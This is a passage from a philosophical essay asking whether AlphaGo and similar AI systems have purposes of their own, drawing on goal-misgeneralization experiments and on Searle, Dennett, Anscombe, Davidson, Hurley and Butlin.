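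The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, and reaching the end of the level merely coincided with that, as being green coincided with being small in Sober's toy. So on a selected-effects theory, the purpose of the running was to get the coin, and an agent that runs past a coin fails to achieve that purpose. Anyone watching the new levels would say instead that the agent wants to reach the end. Neander's approach may give the same answer as the observer, because training can't have selected the network for sensitivity to the coin's location if the network never developed that sensitivity.

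Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) later examined a network from the same research that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the layout. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could often send the simulated mouse somewhere else by altering them. So training had left the network with more than one goal, at least in the sense that it pursued different outcomes in different circumstances.

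Changing the training can also make the history less ambiguous. Langosco's team found that moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare. Ordinary training, which improves average performance, could leave the wrong goal in place, because failing on a few rare levels barely lowers the average. Methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved prevented this more reliably, but not always.

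KataGo's training rewarded winning, so a selected-effects theory implies that when it loses a ring, it is pursuing a win and misjudging the position. By itself, this training history is no better evidence of a purpose than the CoinRun agent's history with coins. But the CoinRun agent often runs on when the coin is right in front of it, whereas KataGo looks for another move once its search reaches the capture of its ring and its estimated chance of winning falls sharply. If KataGo sought only positions that its network rates highly, it would have no reason to let the capture override the network's rating.

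## Whether the purposes are the system's own

Suppose AlphaGo was pursuing a win when it played Lee Sedol. DeepMind had picked that aim before the program existed, and could just as easily have rewarded it for losing. One might conclude that only Lee and the engineers were trying to win, and that AlphaGo was the engineers' instrument. A screwdriver has a *derived purpose*, meaning one that comes entirely from its makers or users. If all of AlphaGo's purposes are derived, it has no *intrinsic purpose*, which it would have regardless of what its makers and users wanted.

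### Borrowed purposes

Searle worked out the most detailed version of this objection long before AlphaGo existed. Applied to the program, it goes like this:

1. Some facts don't depend on what people think, such as the fact that there is snow near the top of Mount Everest. Others hold only relative to people who observe or use things. An object has its mass whatever we think, but it is a screwdriver only relative to us.
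2. All functions are relative to observers or users in this way.
3. So are all computations. A chip contains voltages, which count as symbols only for someone who reads them as symbols.
4. AlphaGo's internal states are therefore about stones and wins only because people interpret them so.
5. To have a goal of its own, a system needs states that are about something without anyone's interpretation, and only conscious beings have these.
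6. AlphaGo isn't conscious, so the goals we ascribe to it are really those of its makers and users.

Philosophers call the aboutness of such states *intentionality*. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, holds that it comes with consciousness. He allows for unconscious beliefs, such as someone's belief about who is president when they aren't thinking about it, but only if those beliefs could become conscious.

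Searle's claim that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative", quoted in Peter Kroes's *Screwdriver Philosophy*, covers organs as well as tools. Biologists can discover that the heart pumps blood and that this keeps the animal alive. But Searle thought that calling this the heart's *function* also expresses the value we place on survival. If we valued thumping noises above everything else, we would say that the heart's function was to thump. Tieffenbach explains that Searle did distinguish the functions of things we use, such as screwdrivers, from those of things like hearts. But on his view both are relative to us, so this relativity can't be what sets AlphaGo apart from a gazelle.

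Even for tools, one can dispute the claim that purposes are observer-relative. Seumas Miller's *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* calls it "either false or trivial". Designers deliberately give a screwdriver its shape, and users intend it to turn screws. If "observer-relative" means only this, nobody would deny it. But then the screwdriver's purpose doesn't depend on who is looking at it, and an archaeologist who took it for a weapon would be wrong.

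The claim about computation seems too strong as well. The voltages in AlphaGo's processors keep making sense as estimates about a game of Go when we change the position, whereas they would soon turn into nonsense if we read them as a weather forecast. Preston reports that Searle foresaw such replies. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might stop us from finding any program we like in any object, but thought the deeper problem would remain, because syntax is "essentially an observer-relative notion". He may be right about the word "symbol", but even if nobody had ever called anything in AlphaGo a symbol, adding a stone to the position would still change its move, usually to one that makes a win more likely.

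So the argument rests mostly on the premise that only conscious beings can have goals of their own. Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative facts doesn't prove this premise, and anyone who thinks that goals consist in a pattern of behaviour or a history of learning will reject it. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes Searle as writing that superintelligent computers would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so would pose no real danger of rising up against us. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine can be dangerous even if its only purposes are the ones people give it, as when a homing torpedo sinks the wrong ship.

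The philosopher Alva Noë made a simpler objection in a 2017 column about Dennett, WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* Even the smartest computers are our tools, he wrote, "and their intentions are our intentions". When we say that a self-driving car intends to avoid an obstacle, we mean that its designers built it to do so. But even the most primitive organism has interests of its own, such as light and food. His later essay *Rage against the machine* went further and denied that computers do anything at all, including writing, playing and even computing.

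The claim that "their intentions are our intentions" fits the car's braking better than it fits move 37, which none of AlphaGo's engineers intended. Noë could reply that the move still served their intention for AlphaGo to win, as a foxhound serves the huntsman when it finds the fox by an unexpected route. But a foxhound also wants things for itself, so serving someone else's purpose doesn't rule out having one's own.

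### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett largely accepts the objection. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he grants that a chess computer has only an artificial, derived goal of beating its opponent, but argues that our own minds are no different in this respect.

He starts with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state called Q, which means roughly "this is a quarter". If a metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake. Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell them apart. In Panama, the machine is right when it accepts a quarter-balboa and wrong when it accepts a US quarter. The reverse was true in the US,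 although nothing inside the machine has changed.

According to Dennett, the reason the vending machine is there determines when the meaning of its state changed. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, its state correctly means "quarter-balboa" the first time it accepts one. If the machine arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing definite, and later ones come to mean "quarter-balboa" once people see that the machine is useful. In unclear cases, there is no hidden fact about the meaning to discover. Most of Dennett's opponents would agree with all of this, since they think that a vending machine doesn't literally mean anything.

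Many philosophers disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose Jones travels to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. He sees one and thinks, as he would put it, "a horse". These philosophers feel that there must be a fact about whether Jones has a false belief about horses or a true belief about the local animals, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks that beyond a certain point there needn't be such a fact, any more than there is with the vending machine.

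### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett uses a thought experiment to persuade people who feel sure that there is such a fact. Imagine that you want to see the 25th century, so you build a large robot to carry a capsule that will keep you asleep until 2401. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and move you to safety. Other sleepers may have robots too, so yours has to work out when to cooperate with them and when to compete. You can't supervise any of this, so the robot has to make its own plans. Some of these may last a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might talk yours out of its mission.

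Dennett's opponents have to say that the robot's purposes all derive from the sleeper's. He argues that ours would then be derived too. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. On this view, we relate to our genes as the robot relates to the sleeper, even though we often ignore their "interests", for instance when we use contraception. So either we have no purposes of our own or, as Dennett believes, our purposes are both derived and real.

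One can object to comparing genes to the sleeper. The sleeper wanted to reach 2401, but genes don't want anything, so it isn't clear how we could have borrowed purposes from them. Dennett admits that deriving real purposes from metaphorical ones looks embarrassing, but he answers that a chain of borrowed purposes ought to end in something blind, such as natural selection. That is a plausible account of where purposes come from. But if the process that produced us had no aims, nobody gave us our purposes in the way that DeepMind gave AlphaGo the aim of winning. Our purposes may have begun with us, or with earlier animals.

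The analogy works better against the idea that a purpose can't be ours if someone else put it there. Parents might raise a daughter to take over the family farm and succeed in making her love farming. Her ambition would come from their plan, but it would still be hers. So the fact that DeepMind chose AlphaGo's aim doesn't by itself show that the aim isn't AlphaGo's.

The daughter can also ask herself whether she wants to farm, and she can leave. Dennett's robot could do something similar, but AlphaGo couldn't, because it had no other aim to weigh against winning and no way to reconsider. It did resign some games, but only because its designers had programmed it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, which was 10% in the published version. An argument that makes the robot's purposes look as real as ours may therefore do little to show that AlphaGo's are.

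AlphaGo also differs from the vending machine. Suppose a Go school buys a copy to encourage children who are learning the game, and the owner wants them to win. The program is now for encouraging children, just as the vending machine is now for collecting balboas, but it will keep beating them until someone changes the software. What its current owner wants determines its use but not the outcome it steers towards. Searle would say that it only behaves as if it were pursuing a win. Even so, this gives us more reason to ascribe a goal to AlphaGo than to a screwdriver, which serves whatever purpose its user has.

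Dretske answered Dennett differently. He thought the robot's states would have only borrowed meanings when it was new, but would probably acquire their own as it learned from its surroundings. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned, and he questioned whether such a line exists. AlphaGo more or less had one, because DeepMind froze its networks before the match.

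### Things that keep themselves going

Noë's claim that even simple organisms have interests of their own belongs to an older tradition, in which purposes come from the way living things maintain themselves. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called an organism a *natural purpose* because it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree grows leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. The wheels of a watch move one another but don't make one another, and the watch can't replace a missing part. Kant thought we can't make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, though he didn't claim to know that nature contains purposes.

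Hans Jonas used the contrast to attack the 1943 essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, which discussed a torpedo that steers by feedback. He thought the essay confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but an animal stops existing if it stops breathing, eating and replacing its own material. Jonas thought this was why things matter to an animal. Noë quotes Jonas approvingly on this theme, and adds that without disturbance there would be no games and no goals.

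Evan Thompson applied the idea to bacteria in *Mind in Life* (2007). Some bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. Sugar is food for them because they have to break it down to stay alive, not because of its chemistry alone. According to Thompson, a bacterium that keeps itself alive in this way has a point of view from which some things are better than others.

A system may have to do something to keep existing without that thing mattering to it. A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, turns it into vapour and draws in fresh air, and if any of this stops, the flame goes out. Yet few people think that wax matters to the flame. Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed in 2005 that for something to matter to a system, the system also has to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them, which bacteria do and flames don't.

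Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno dealt with flames differently in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). On their account, a part has a function if

- it helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to,
- that organisation produces and maintains the part in turn, and
- the system keeps itself going through several different parts that depend on one another.

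The heart qualifies because it supplies the body's cells with oxygen and food, and those cells build and repair the heart. The flame has no separate parts that do different jobs, so nothing in it has a function. In a selected-effects theory, functions depend on the past, but here they depend on how the system works now, so the working heart of Davidson's chance replica would have a function from its first moment.

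| | Does its activity keep it going? | Does it make and renew its own parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes | yes |
| Candle flame | yes | no, it has no distinct parts |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | partly, by returning to its charger | no |
| AlphaGo | no | no |

AlphaGo completely fails the test of having something at stake in what it does. None of its moves supplied it with electricity or repaired a processor. Losing the fourth game to Lee changed neither its weights nor its prospects for the fifth. Lee, who had publicly apologised after losing the third game, clearly did have something at stake. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, even though it had just beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. Defeats in training did change its weights, but this doesn't harm a system that has no interests yet.

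People did everything that kept AlphaGo running. Winning may have kept it in existence indirectly, because DeepMind would have abandoned a weak program. Wheat also survives because people find it useful, but it builds its own cells out of water, air and soil, and farmers only improve its chances.

AlphaGo also falls short of a definition of an agent that Dennett called "pretty good". In his conversation with Carroll, he described an agent as something with purposes and self-control that can fend for itself and prolong its existence. It can "fend off dissolution", which a mountain can't. A frog meets this definition. But Dennett had earlier called a thermostat a little agent, although it doesn't fend for itself at all. He had also mentioned arguing at the Santa Fe Institute that tornadoes, which do sustain themselves for a while, are not agents, because they don't use information as a thermostat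 does. He thinks that agents come in all sizes and shapes, so he may not have wanted one definition to cover every case.

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues make a broader case against artificial agency in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). An organism's world doesn't come divided into options, so the organism first has to pick out what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues argue that it can do this because it has to work to stay alive. An algorithm, by contrast, starts with a problem that somebody has already defined, as AlphaGo did. The board has 361 points, the rules determine which moves are legal, and AlphaGo never had to pick out the board from everything else in the room.

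But someone solving a chess problem from the newspaper is also working on a problem that somebody else defined, and she certainly has a goal. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that she first had to decide that the problem was worth her time. They also hold that no algorithm could ever do what organisms do here, which is much harder to establish than that AlphaGo couldn't.

### Bees, mules and robots

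When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears out part of her abdomen, and she dies. Stinging has a purpose, but it can't be to keep the bee alive. Defenders of the organisational account can say that the colony maintains itself and that the sting contributes to that. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) explained the functions of reproductive organs similarly, by treating parents and offspring as one system that maintains itself across generations. This works for functions but is less satisfying for goals, because the bee, not the colony, chases the intruder and adjusts her flight when he runs.

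A better reply is that maintaining itself makes something able to have purposes, but not every purpose has to serve its survival. This also allows for hunger strikers, and for the retired woman who badly wants to win at Go though nothing depends on it. AlphaGo would still have no purposes of its own. But self-maintenance then no longer explains why the bee wants to sting or the woman wants to win. That needs another explanation, and if it also fits AlphaGo, it is less obvious why self-maintenance should be required as well.

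Mules almost never reproduce, but they eat, heal and avoid danger like other animals. They are a problem only for the view that purposes require the ability to reproduce.

In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. When its battery ran low, a tortoise headed for a light in its hutch, where it could recharge. This response to a threat to its own running seems to go some way towards meeting Di Paolo's standard, but a flat battery only stopped the tortoise, and Walter could start it again the next day. In 2025, Philippe Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University presented robots built from magnetic bars that can take up more bars to grow or replace parts. People still manufacture the bars, but animals don't make everything they need either; humans, for example, have to get vitamin C from food.

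Dennett's robot, whose only purpose is to protect a sleeping person, goes further still toward maintaining itself, since it finds its own energy for four centuries. If it could also make its own spare parts, someone who thinks purposes require self-maintenance would have little reason to deny that it has them, even though it exists only for someone else's sake. So the requirement doesn't exclude all machines. It excludes AlphaGo because AlphaGo doesn't maintain itself, not because people built it.

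### Does AlphaGo play Go?

If AlphaGo has no purposes of its own, it may not have been playing Go at all. In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Lyre (2019) first considers what the stones could mean to the program. A Go stone gets its meaning from its role in the game and doesn't refer to anything, unlike a word such as "tree", which has its meaning partly because it refers to things in the world. AlphaGo could learn a stone's role from the rules and from practice, so in this respect it doesn't seem to lack anything essential.

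Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a god creating an exact copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes, in which one man does just what an English mathematician does when he calculates. On Lyre's reading, this man is not calculating, because he is not part of an established practice of mathematics. From Wittgenstein's point of view, rules need a public practice in which people can correct each other, and AlphaGo doesn't play Go because it doesn't share in such a practice. Lyre calls these ideas radical and controversial, but he agrees that AlphaGo and its successors have no grounding beyond the role of the stones.

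This seems to understate AlphaGo's ties to human players. It learned from their games and played Lee in public under agreed rules, and professionals have studied its moves ever since. Lyre accepts that translation programs have an indirect social grounding because they learn from texts written by members of a linguistic community. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo should have some indirect grounding in the practice of Go, and AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games, should have less.

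Bernard Suits's account of games gives a stronger reason to doubt that AlphaGo plays. *The Grasshopper* (1978) argues that playing a game means accepting rules that make a task harder than it needs to be, because one wants to do it that way. Lee could have tried to cheat and chose not to. AlphaGo could not accept or reject the rules, since its search considered only legal moves. In this sense, only Lee was playing. But people also use "play" for choosing legal moves that are likely to win, and AlphaGo did that. It would also be odd to say that Lee lost his four games to the engineers, since none of them could have beaten him.

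Carchidi's *Do submarines swim?* (2022) asks why so many people described AlphaGo in human terms. The title recalls the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Carchidi cites a study which found that Chinese and American newspapers both often treated the match as raising questions about the boundary between humans and machines. He traces this to what the linguist Noam Chomsky calls *methodological dualism*. Physics made progress by giving up common sense, but people who study the mind hold on to it and impose demands they would never make in other sciences. They therefore miss what is distinctive about human intelligence. When a machine does something impressive, they apply the same crude ideas to it and conclude that it is like us.

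This may well explain why some people saw Lee's defeat as a defeat for humanity, but it doesn't show that any particular description of AlphaGo is false. People also rely on common sense when they insist that a machine can't want anything. If we should judge minds by the standards of the other sciences, we should use words such as "goal" wherever they help to explain what happens, even if the result is as counter-intuitive as modern physics. Carchidi's warning is more useful against inferring from "it pursues a win" that "it is ambitious" or "it was proud of move 37". Nothing in AlphaGo's design or behaviour supports these further descriptions.

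### From purposes to interests

If something has purposes of its own, things can apparently go well or badly for it. Many people think this is true of plants, which presumably feel nothing. Drought is bad for a tomato plant, not only for the gardener. Some environmental philosophers conclude that we have moral reasons to consider plants for their own sake.

In *The Good of Non-Sentient Entities* (2013), John Basl and Ronald Sandler explain how water can be good for a tomato plant that has no desires. The plant's parts have ends, such as drawing up water, and things go well for the plant when it achieves them. Natural selection gave the parts these ends, but people can select traits too. Engineers can design a bacterium that produces a drug, and Basl and Sandler see no good reason to deny that it has a good of its own just because people chose its traits. It is then hard to exclude ordinary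 artefacts, since people also choose their parts for what they do. A car would have a good of its own, and rust would be bad for the car as well as for its owner.

Drought is bad for a seedless grapevine, even though growers bred it entirely for the benefit of people who eat the grapes. This weakens the natural objection that a car's good is really its owner's because the car was made to serve the owner. One could say instead that vines maintain themselves and cars don't. That matches most people's view of which things have a good of their own, but it gives up the idea that a history of selection is enough to have one.

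If a history of selection is enough, AlphaGo has a good of its own too. Training kept what helped it to win, so losing to Lee would have been bad for AlphaGo, and corrupting its weights would be worse. Basl and Sandler regard the extension to artefacts as a drawback of their account. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl used the parallel to argue that organisms without feelings don't matter morally for their own sake, since artefacts plainly don't. On that view, DeepMind didn't wrong AlphaGo by retiring it, any more than a gardener wrongs a tomato plant by letting it wither.

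## Whether having a purpose requires understanding it

A tomato plant draws up water without knowing that it needs any, while the gardener who waters it knows what she is doing and why. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than where a purpose came from or whose interests it serves. They hold that acting for a purpose means acting in light of a reason, which only a being that grasps reasons can do. If so, AlphaGo had no purpose when it played move 37, and a gazelle has none when it leaps. But the best-known defenders of demanding views about reasons disagree about how much animals and machines lack. Some deny them only an agent's reasons, while Donald Davidson also denied them beliefs and desires.

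### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If you ask me why I am standing on your hose and I answer "I didn't know I was", the question doesn't apply, and I wasn't standing on it intentionally. It also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the spasm people sometimes have when falling asleep. The question still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", but Anscombe adds that if nobody could ever give any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

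The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus intentionally struck a man on the road, and the man was his father, but he didn't intentionally strike his father. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how such descriptions form a series. A man moves his arm up and down to pump water, and he pumps water to replenish the house's supply. In Anscombe's example, the water is also poisoned, and he may be pumping to kill the people in the house.

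AlphaGo can't answer questions about its reasons, but neither can a cat, and Anscombe thought cats have intentions. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) quotes her description of a cat that crouches and slinks along with its eye on a bird. We ask why it is slinking, and answer that it is stalking the bird. In a later paper, she imagined a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed and gets stuck in birdlime, a glue that trappers use. The bird meant to land on the twig but not in the glue. We can say this without supposing that the bird has any thoughts about descriptions of what it does.

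Philosophers disagree about what justifies choosing one description over the other. Martin Gustafsson thinks we rely on knowing what is good for birds of that kind. Richter objects that we can often just see what an animal is trying to do, as when a dog is plainly trying to eat chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. AlphaGo belongs to no species and may have no good of its own. That would make the account hard to extend to AlphaGo if Gustafsson were right, but it wouldn't matter on Richter's view.

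Hearts also do one thing in order to do another, yet nobody thinks that they intend anything. In *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, Marcus attributes the difference between a heart and a cat stalking a bird to perception. The right side of the heart squeezes in order to send blood to the lungs, but it isn't guided by anything it perceives. The cat chooses a route that keeps it out of the bird's sight because it is stalking the bird. Marcus concludes that the cat must in some sense know that it is stalking. He thinks that people, unlike cats, can settle on an aim and then do nothing about it until next week, and that a person's intention is a judgment about what to do.

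So Anscombe's test doesn't deny purposes or even intentions to animals. She didn't discuss programs like AlphaGo, but we can extend her account to them. Unlike a heart, AlphaGo does one thing in doing another, since it tries to win the game by placing a stone, and the current position guides it. Like the bird, it acts under some descriptions and not others. It played move 37 as a move with a good chance of winning, but we have no evidence that it played it as a move that makes the stones work together. Someone could still object that AlphaGo doesn't perceive the board and only receives numbers that represent it, but that objection is about perception, not about the ability to answer "Why?"

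### Davidson on belief and surprise

Davidson's conclusion was much harsher. An intention requires beliefs and desires, and he argued that no creature without language has either. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument:

1. A creature that has any desires, hopes or intentions also has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of a belief has language.
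4. So a creature without language has no desires, hopes or intentions.

Hardly anyone would accept step 2 without an argument, and Davidson supported it by appealing to surprise. Suppose I believe I have a coin in my pocket, but find it empty. To be surprised, rather than just replace one expectation with another, I have to realise that what I believed was false. That requires the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false whatever I think. Davidson thought we get this idea by talking with other people about a world we share.

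Roskies replies that the argument fails whichever way we understand "the concept of a belief". Psychologists often test for this concept with a story. A boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. Asked where the boy will look for it, most children under four point to the cupboard where the chocolate is now. But a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has a belief about the ball, so step 2 is false if having the concept means passing this test. Some researchers report that infants pass versions of the test that need no words. If they are right, step 3 is false instead.

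Davidson may have meant only a grasp that the world can differ from how one took it to be. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen as they watched. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes this as evidence that surprise doesn't need language. A defender of Davidson could say that the infants' brains registered a mismatch but the infants didn't realise that they had been wrong. That may be true, but we can then no longer observe surprise in a creature that doesn't talk, and it is less obvious that every creature with beliefs must be capable of it.

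AlphaGo also registers mismatches. During training, the difference between the predicted winner and the actual one changed the value network's weights. In the game it lost to Lee Sedol, its estimate of its chance of winning fell some moves after its mistake, but nothing in the published design would make it record that the earlier estimate had been wrong. It continued from the new one. This is at most the kind of surprise Davidson's defender would attribute to the infants.

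On Davidson's argument, the gazelle's leaps would still have a function and a free-floating rationale, but neither the gazelle nor AlphaGo would have an agent's reasons or any goal that involves wanting something. He knew that we explain animals' behaviour by their beliefs and desires all the time. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he compared this with an observer who has no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile than to say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thought the observer might be justified but would be wrong. Anyone who identifies goals with patterns of behaviour will answer that the missile does have a goal, and that Davidson has only shown that it doesn't have one in the way a person does.

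### Giving and asking for reasons

In 1956, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote that when we say someone knows something, we are describing what is going on in her and also placing her state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Dennett told Carroll that this space came into existence with language and contains only one species. Before language, no agents on Earth compared notes, argued or explained anything.

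Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes conversation as a game in which the players keep score. If I say that the curtain is red, I commit myself to its being coloured and rule out its being green. You may ask what entitles me to say so, and if I have no answer, I lose the right to keep saying it. Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. It may be more reliable than I am, but its squawk commits it to nothing, so on Brandom's account it hasn't claimed that anything is red.

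AlphaGo's estimates are consistent with each other to some extent. If it gives Black a 65% chance of winning, it gives White 35%. But this follows from how the value network is built, and nobody can challenge AlphaGo to defend the 65% or withdraw it. AlphaGo therefore takes no part in the practice that Brandom describes, and neither does the gazelle, so both lack agent's reasons in his sense.

Brandom's account doesn't rule out purposes in systems that act without understanding their reasons, because it is mainly about what it takes to have concepts and make claims. In later work, he distinguishes this from the practical way an animal deals with its surroundings, adjusting what it does according to the results. A predator can pursue its prey in that way without claiming anything. Brandom would presumably say that it doesn't know it is pursuing prey, at least not as something it could give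 reasons for.

### Reasons that the agent doesn't reflect on

Susan Hurley thought that philosophers overrate reflection because they start from reasons for belief. In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) and a later version of it, she starts from reasons for action. In *Making sense of animals*, she argues that an animal can act for a reason of its own even if it can use that reason in only a few kinds of situation, which she calls islands of practical rationality. The animal doesn't have to be conscious of its reason, just as a person can act for an unconscious one.

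Hurley sets two conditions. First, means and ends must be separable, so that the animal can try different ways of reaching the same end and respond differently to the same sight when it has a different end. Second, the animal must be able to make a mistake by its own standards. A conditioned reflex fails the first condition. A dog that has learned to salivate where its food normally appears will still do so when an experimenter arranges for salivating to prevent the food from coming, so it isn't salivating in order to get food.

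One of Hurley's examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee whom Sarah Boysen studied. When Sheba pointed at one of two dishes of sweets, the experimenter gave that dish to another chimpanzee and gave Sheba the remaining one. She kept pointing at the larger amount and so kept getting the smaller one. Sheba had also learned some numerals, and when cards with numerals replaced the sweets, she pointed at the smaller number and got more. When the sweets came back, she went back to pointing at the larger amount. She seems to have had a reason for pointing at less, but she could act on it only with symbols.

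AlphaGo's island would be the game of Go. Its search partly meets Hurley's first condition, because it rejects a move that usually works if the move fails in the current position. It can also reach a win in countless ways. But winning is its only end, so it can't play the same position differently for the sake of another end, such as a quiet game. Hurley's second condition is easier to meet. A move that lets the opponent win is a mistake relative to the end of winning, and the search itself sometimes detects such mistakes.

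In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees with Hurley that many animals are neither full intentional agents nor bundles of reflexes, but he doubts that everyday psychological terms such as "intention" are a good way to describe the control systems in between. We have a better description of AlphaGo, in terms of visits, estimates and weights. But that description is compatible with saying that the program avoided a move because the reply was too strong, just as a description of Sheba's brain would be compatible with saying that she wanted more sweets.

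The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock reaches a similar conclusion from a different idea of what reasons are. In *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009), he argues that reasons are normally facts rather than states of mind. If I take an umbrella because it is raining, my reason is the rain, not my belief about it. An animal can respond to a fact without having thoughts about its own beliefs. A chimpanzee that picks a thin stick because the hole in the termite mound is narrow can act on that fact without thinking "this is a reason". But this view makes it less clear why a thermostat doesn't respond to reasons too, and excluding it requires something like Hurley's conditions.

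In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty (2025) argues that an animal that works out a new means to an end for itself is probably self-conscious. He therefore thinks this sort of rationality may involve more than Hurley allows. He presents the claim as a conditional and mainly defends the link between the two abilities. Move 37 was also a new means to an end, but nobody has shown that AlphaGo needed any self-awareness to find it.

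### Huckleberry Finn

People sometimes act for good reasons they would reject. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says he's white. Afterwards Huck thinks he has done wrong and blames himself for being weak.

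In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit. During the journey, Huck has listened to Jim's hopes and fears and come to see him as a person like himself, which is why he can't bring himself to betray him. Huck would probably have handed over a stolen horse. Jim's humanity is a good reason to protect him, and Huck acts for that reason, although he would deny that it is one.

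Arpaly's interpretation depends on Huck's reluctance coming from what he had noticed about Jim, and the novel gives a good deal of support for this. If Huck would have felt the same about anything that looked frightened, a critic could plausibly say that he was only squeamish and that his good deed was an accident.

If Arpaly is right, someone can act for a reason without knowing that it is a good one. That removes one of the more demanding conditions, but Huck's case is still very different from the gazelle's. Huck has noticed what makes his action right, whereas no gazelle, as far as we know, has noticed that its leaps advertise its fitness. He also has a full set of human concepts, so his case can't show that a creature without any concepts could act for reasons.

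### Looking ahead with a model

A middle position makes purpose depend on whether a system works out what its actions will lead to and chooses accordingly. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that there are several forms of agency, and that artificial reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal one. He thinks that systems that also use a model of their environment to search forward can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

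An animal that presses a lever out of habit does so because pressing brought food in the past, but it may not expect food now. Looking ahead might make this difference because, in forward search, the expected result is represented before the choice, and the choice depends on it. *Discovering Agents* uses a similar idea of a reason, in which an agent chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants.

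Suppose that AlphaGo is considering moves A and B, and that B's estimates average 0.10 on the scale from −1 to +1. A has averaged 0.40 over 20 simulations, but the search then finds a reply, R, that captures several stones, and every later simulation of A goes through R and scores −0.60. After nine of these, A's average is

(20 × 0.40 − 9 × 0.60) / 29 ≈ 0.09

and B is now ahead. If we ignore the bonus for less-visited moves, the search switches to B at this point, and with enough time it will play B. If we add a stone to the board that makes R impossible, the search stays with A. So AlphaGo rejected A because of R. It represented R, predicted what would follow, and would have chosen differently without it.

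AlphaGo acts on a fairly thin reason, since nothing in its search tree identifies the loss of those stones as what makes the position poor. A strong player who rejected A would normally know that the loss was the problem. She might also conclude that the same group will be in danger elsewhere on the board, which the tree can represent only if AlphaGo searches the lines where that happens.

The policy network on its own doesn't pass Butlin's test so easily. It may rate A below B because moves like A have led to trouble before, without predicting R this time. Experiments have found that a chess network can look ahead internally, so AlphaGo's policy network might also do so without a separate search. But it is an older and simpler design, and no one has published such a test on it. On present evidence, the case that the whole program acts for reasons is much stronger than the case that the network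 does.

Several recent proposals also make a model of the world central. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, and allows that machines may have this ability. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires, to follow coherently from a world model, and to have causes we can trace. AlphaGo's search meets the first proposal's requirement almost literally, since it works out what would happen after moves that the program may never play. AlphaGo also does well on the last two criteria of Wilson and colleagues, but whether it has beliefs and desires remains disputed.

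### Whose model is it?

Programmers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go, but a supplied model seems a poor ground for denying that a system acts for its own reasons. A child usually learns the rules of Go because someone tells her. If she then avoids a move because it would let her opponent capture five stones, the reason is hers even though someone else gave her the rules. Butlin's learning criterion from 2022 does exclude planners that merely use a model their programmers supplied, but it is a criterion for being a minimal agent, which doesn't have to be a criterion for having reasons.

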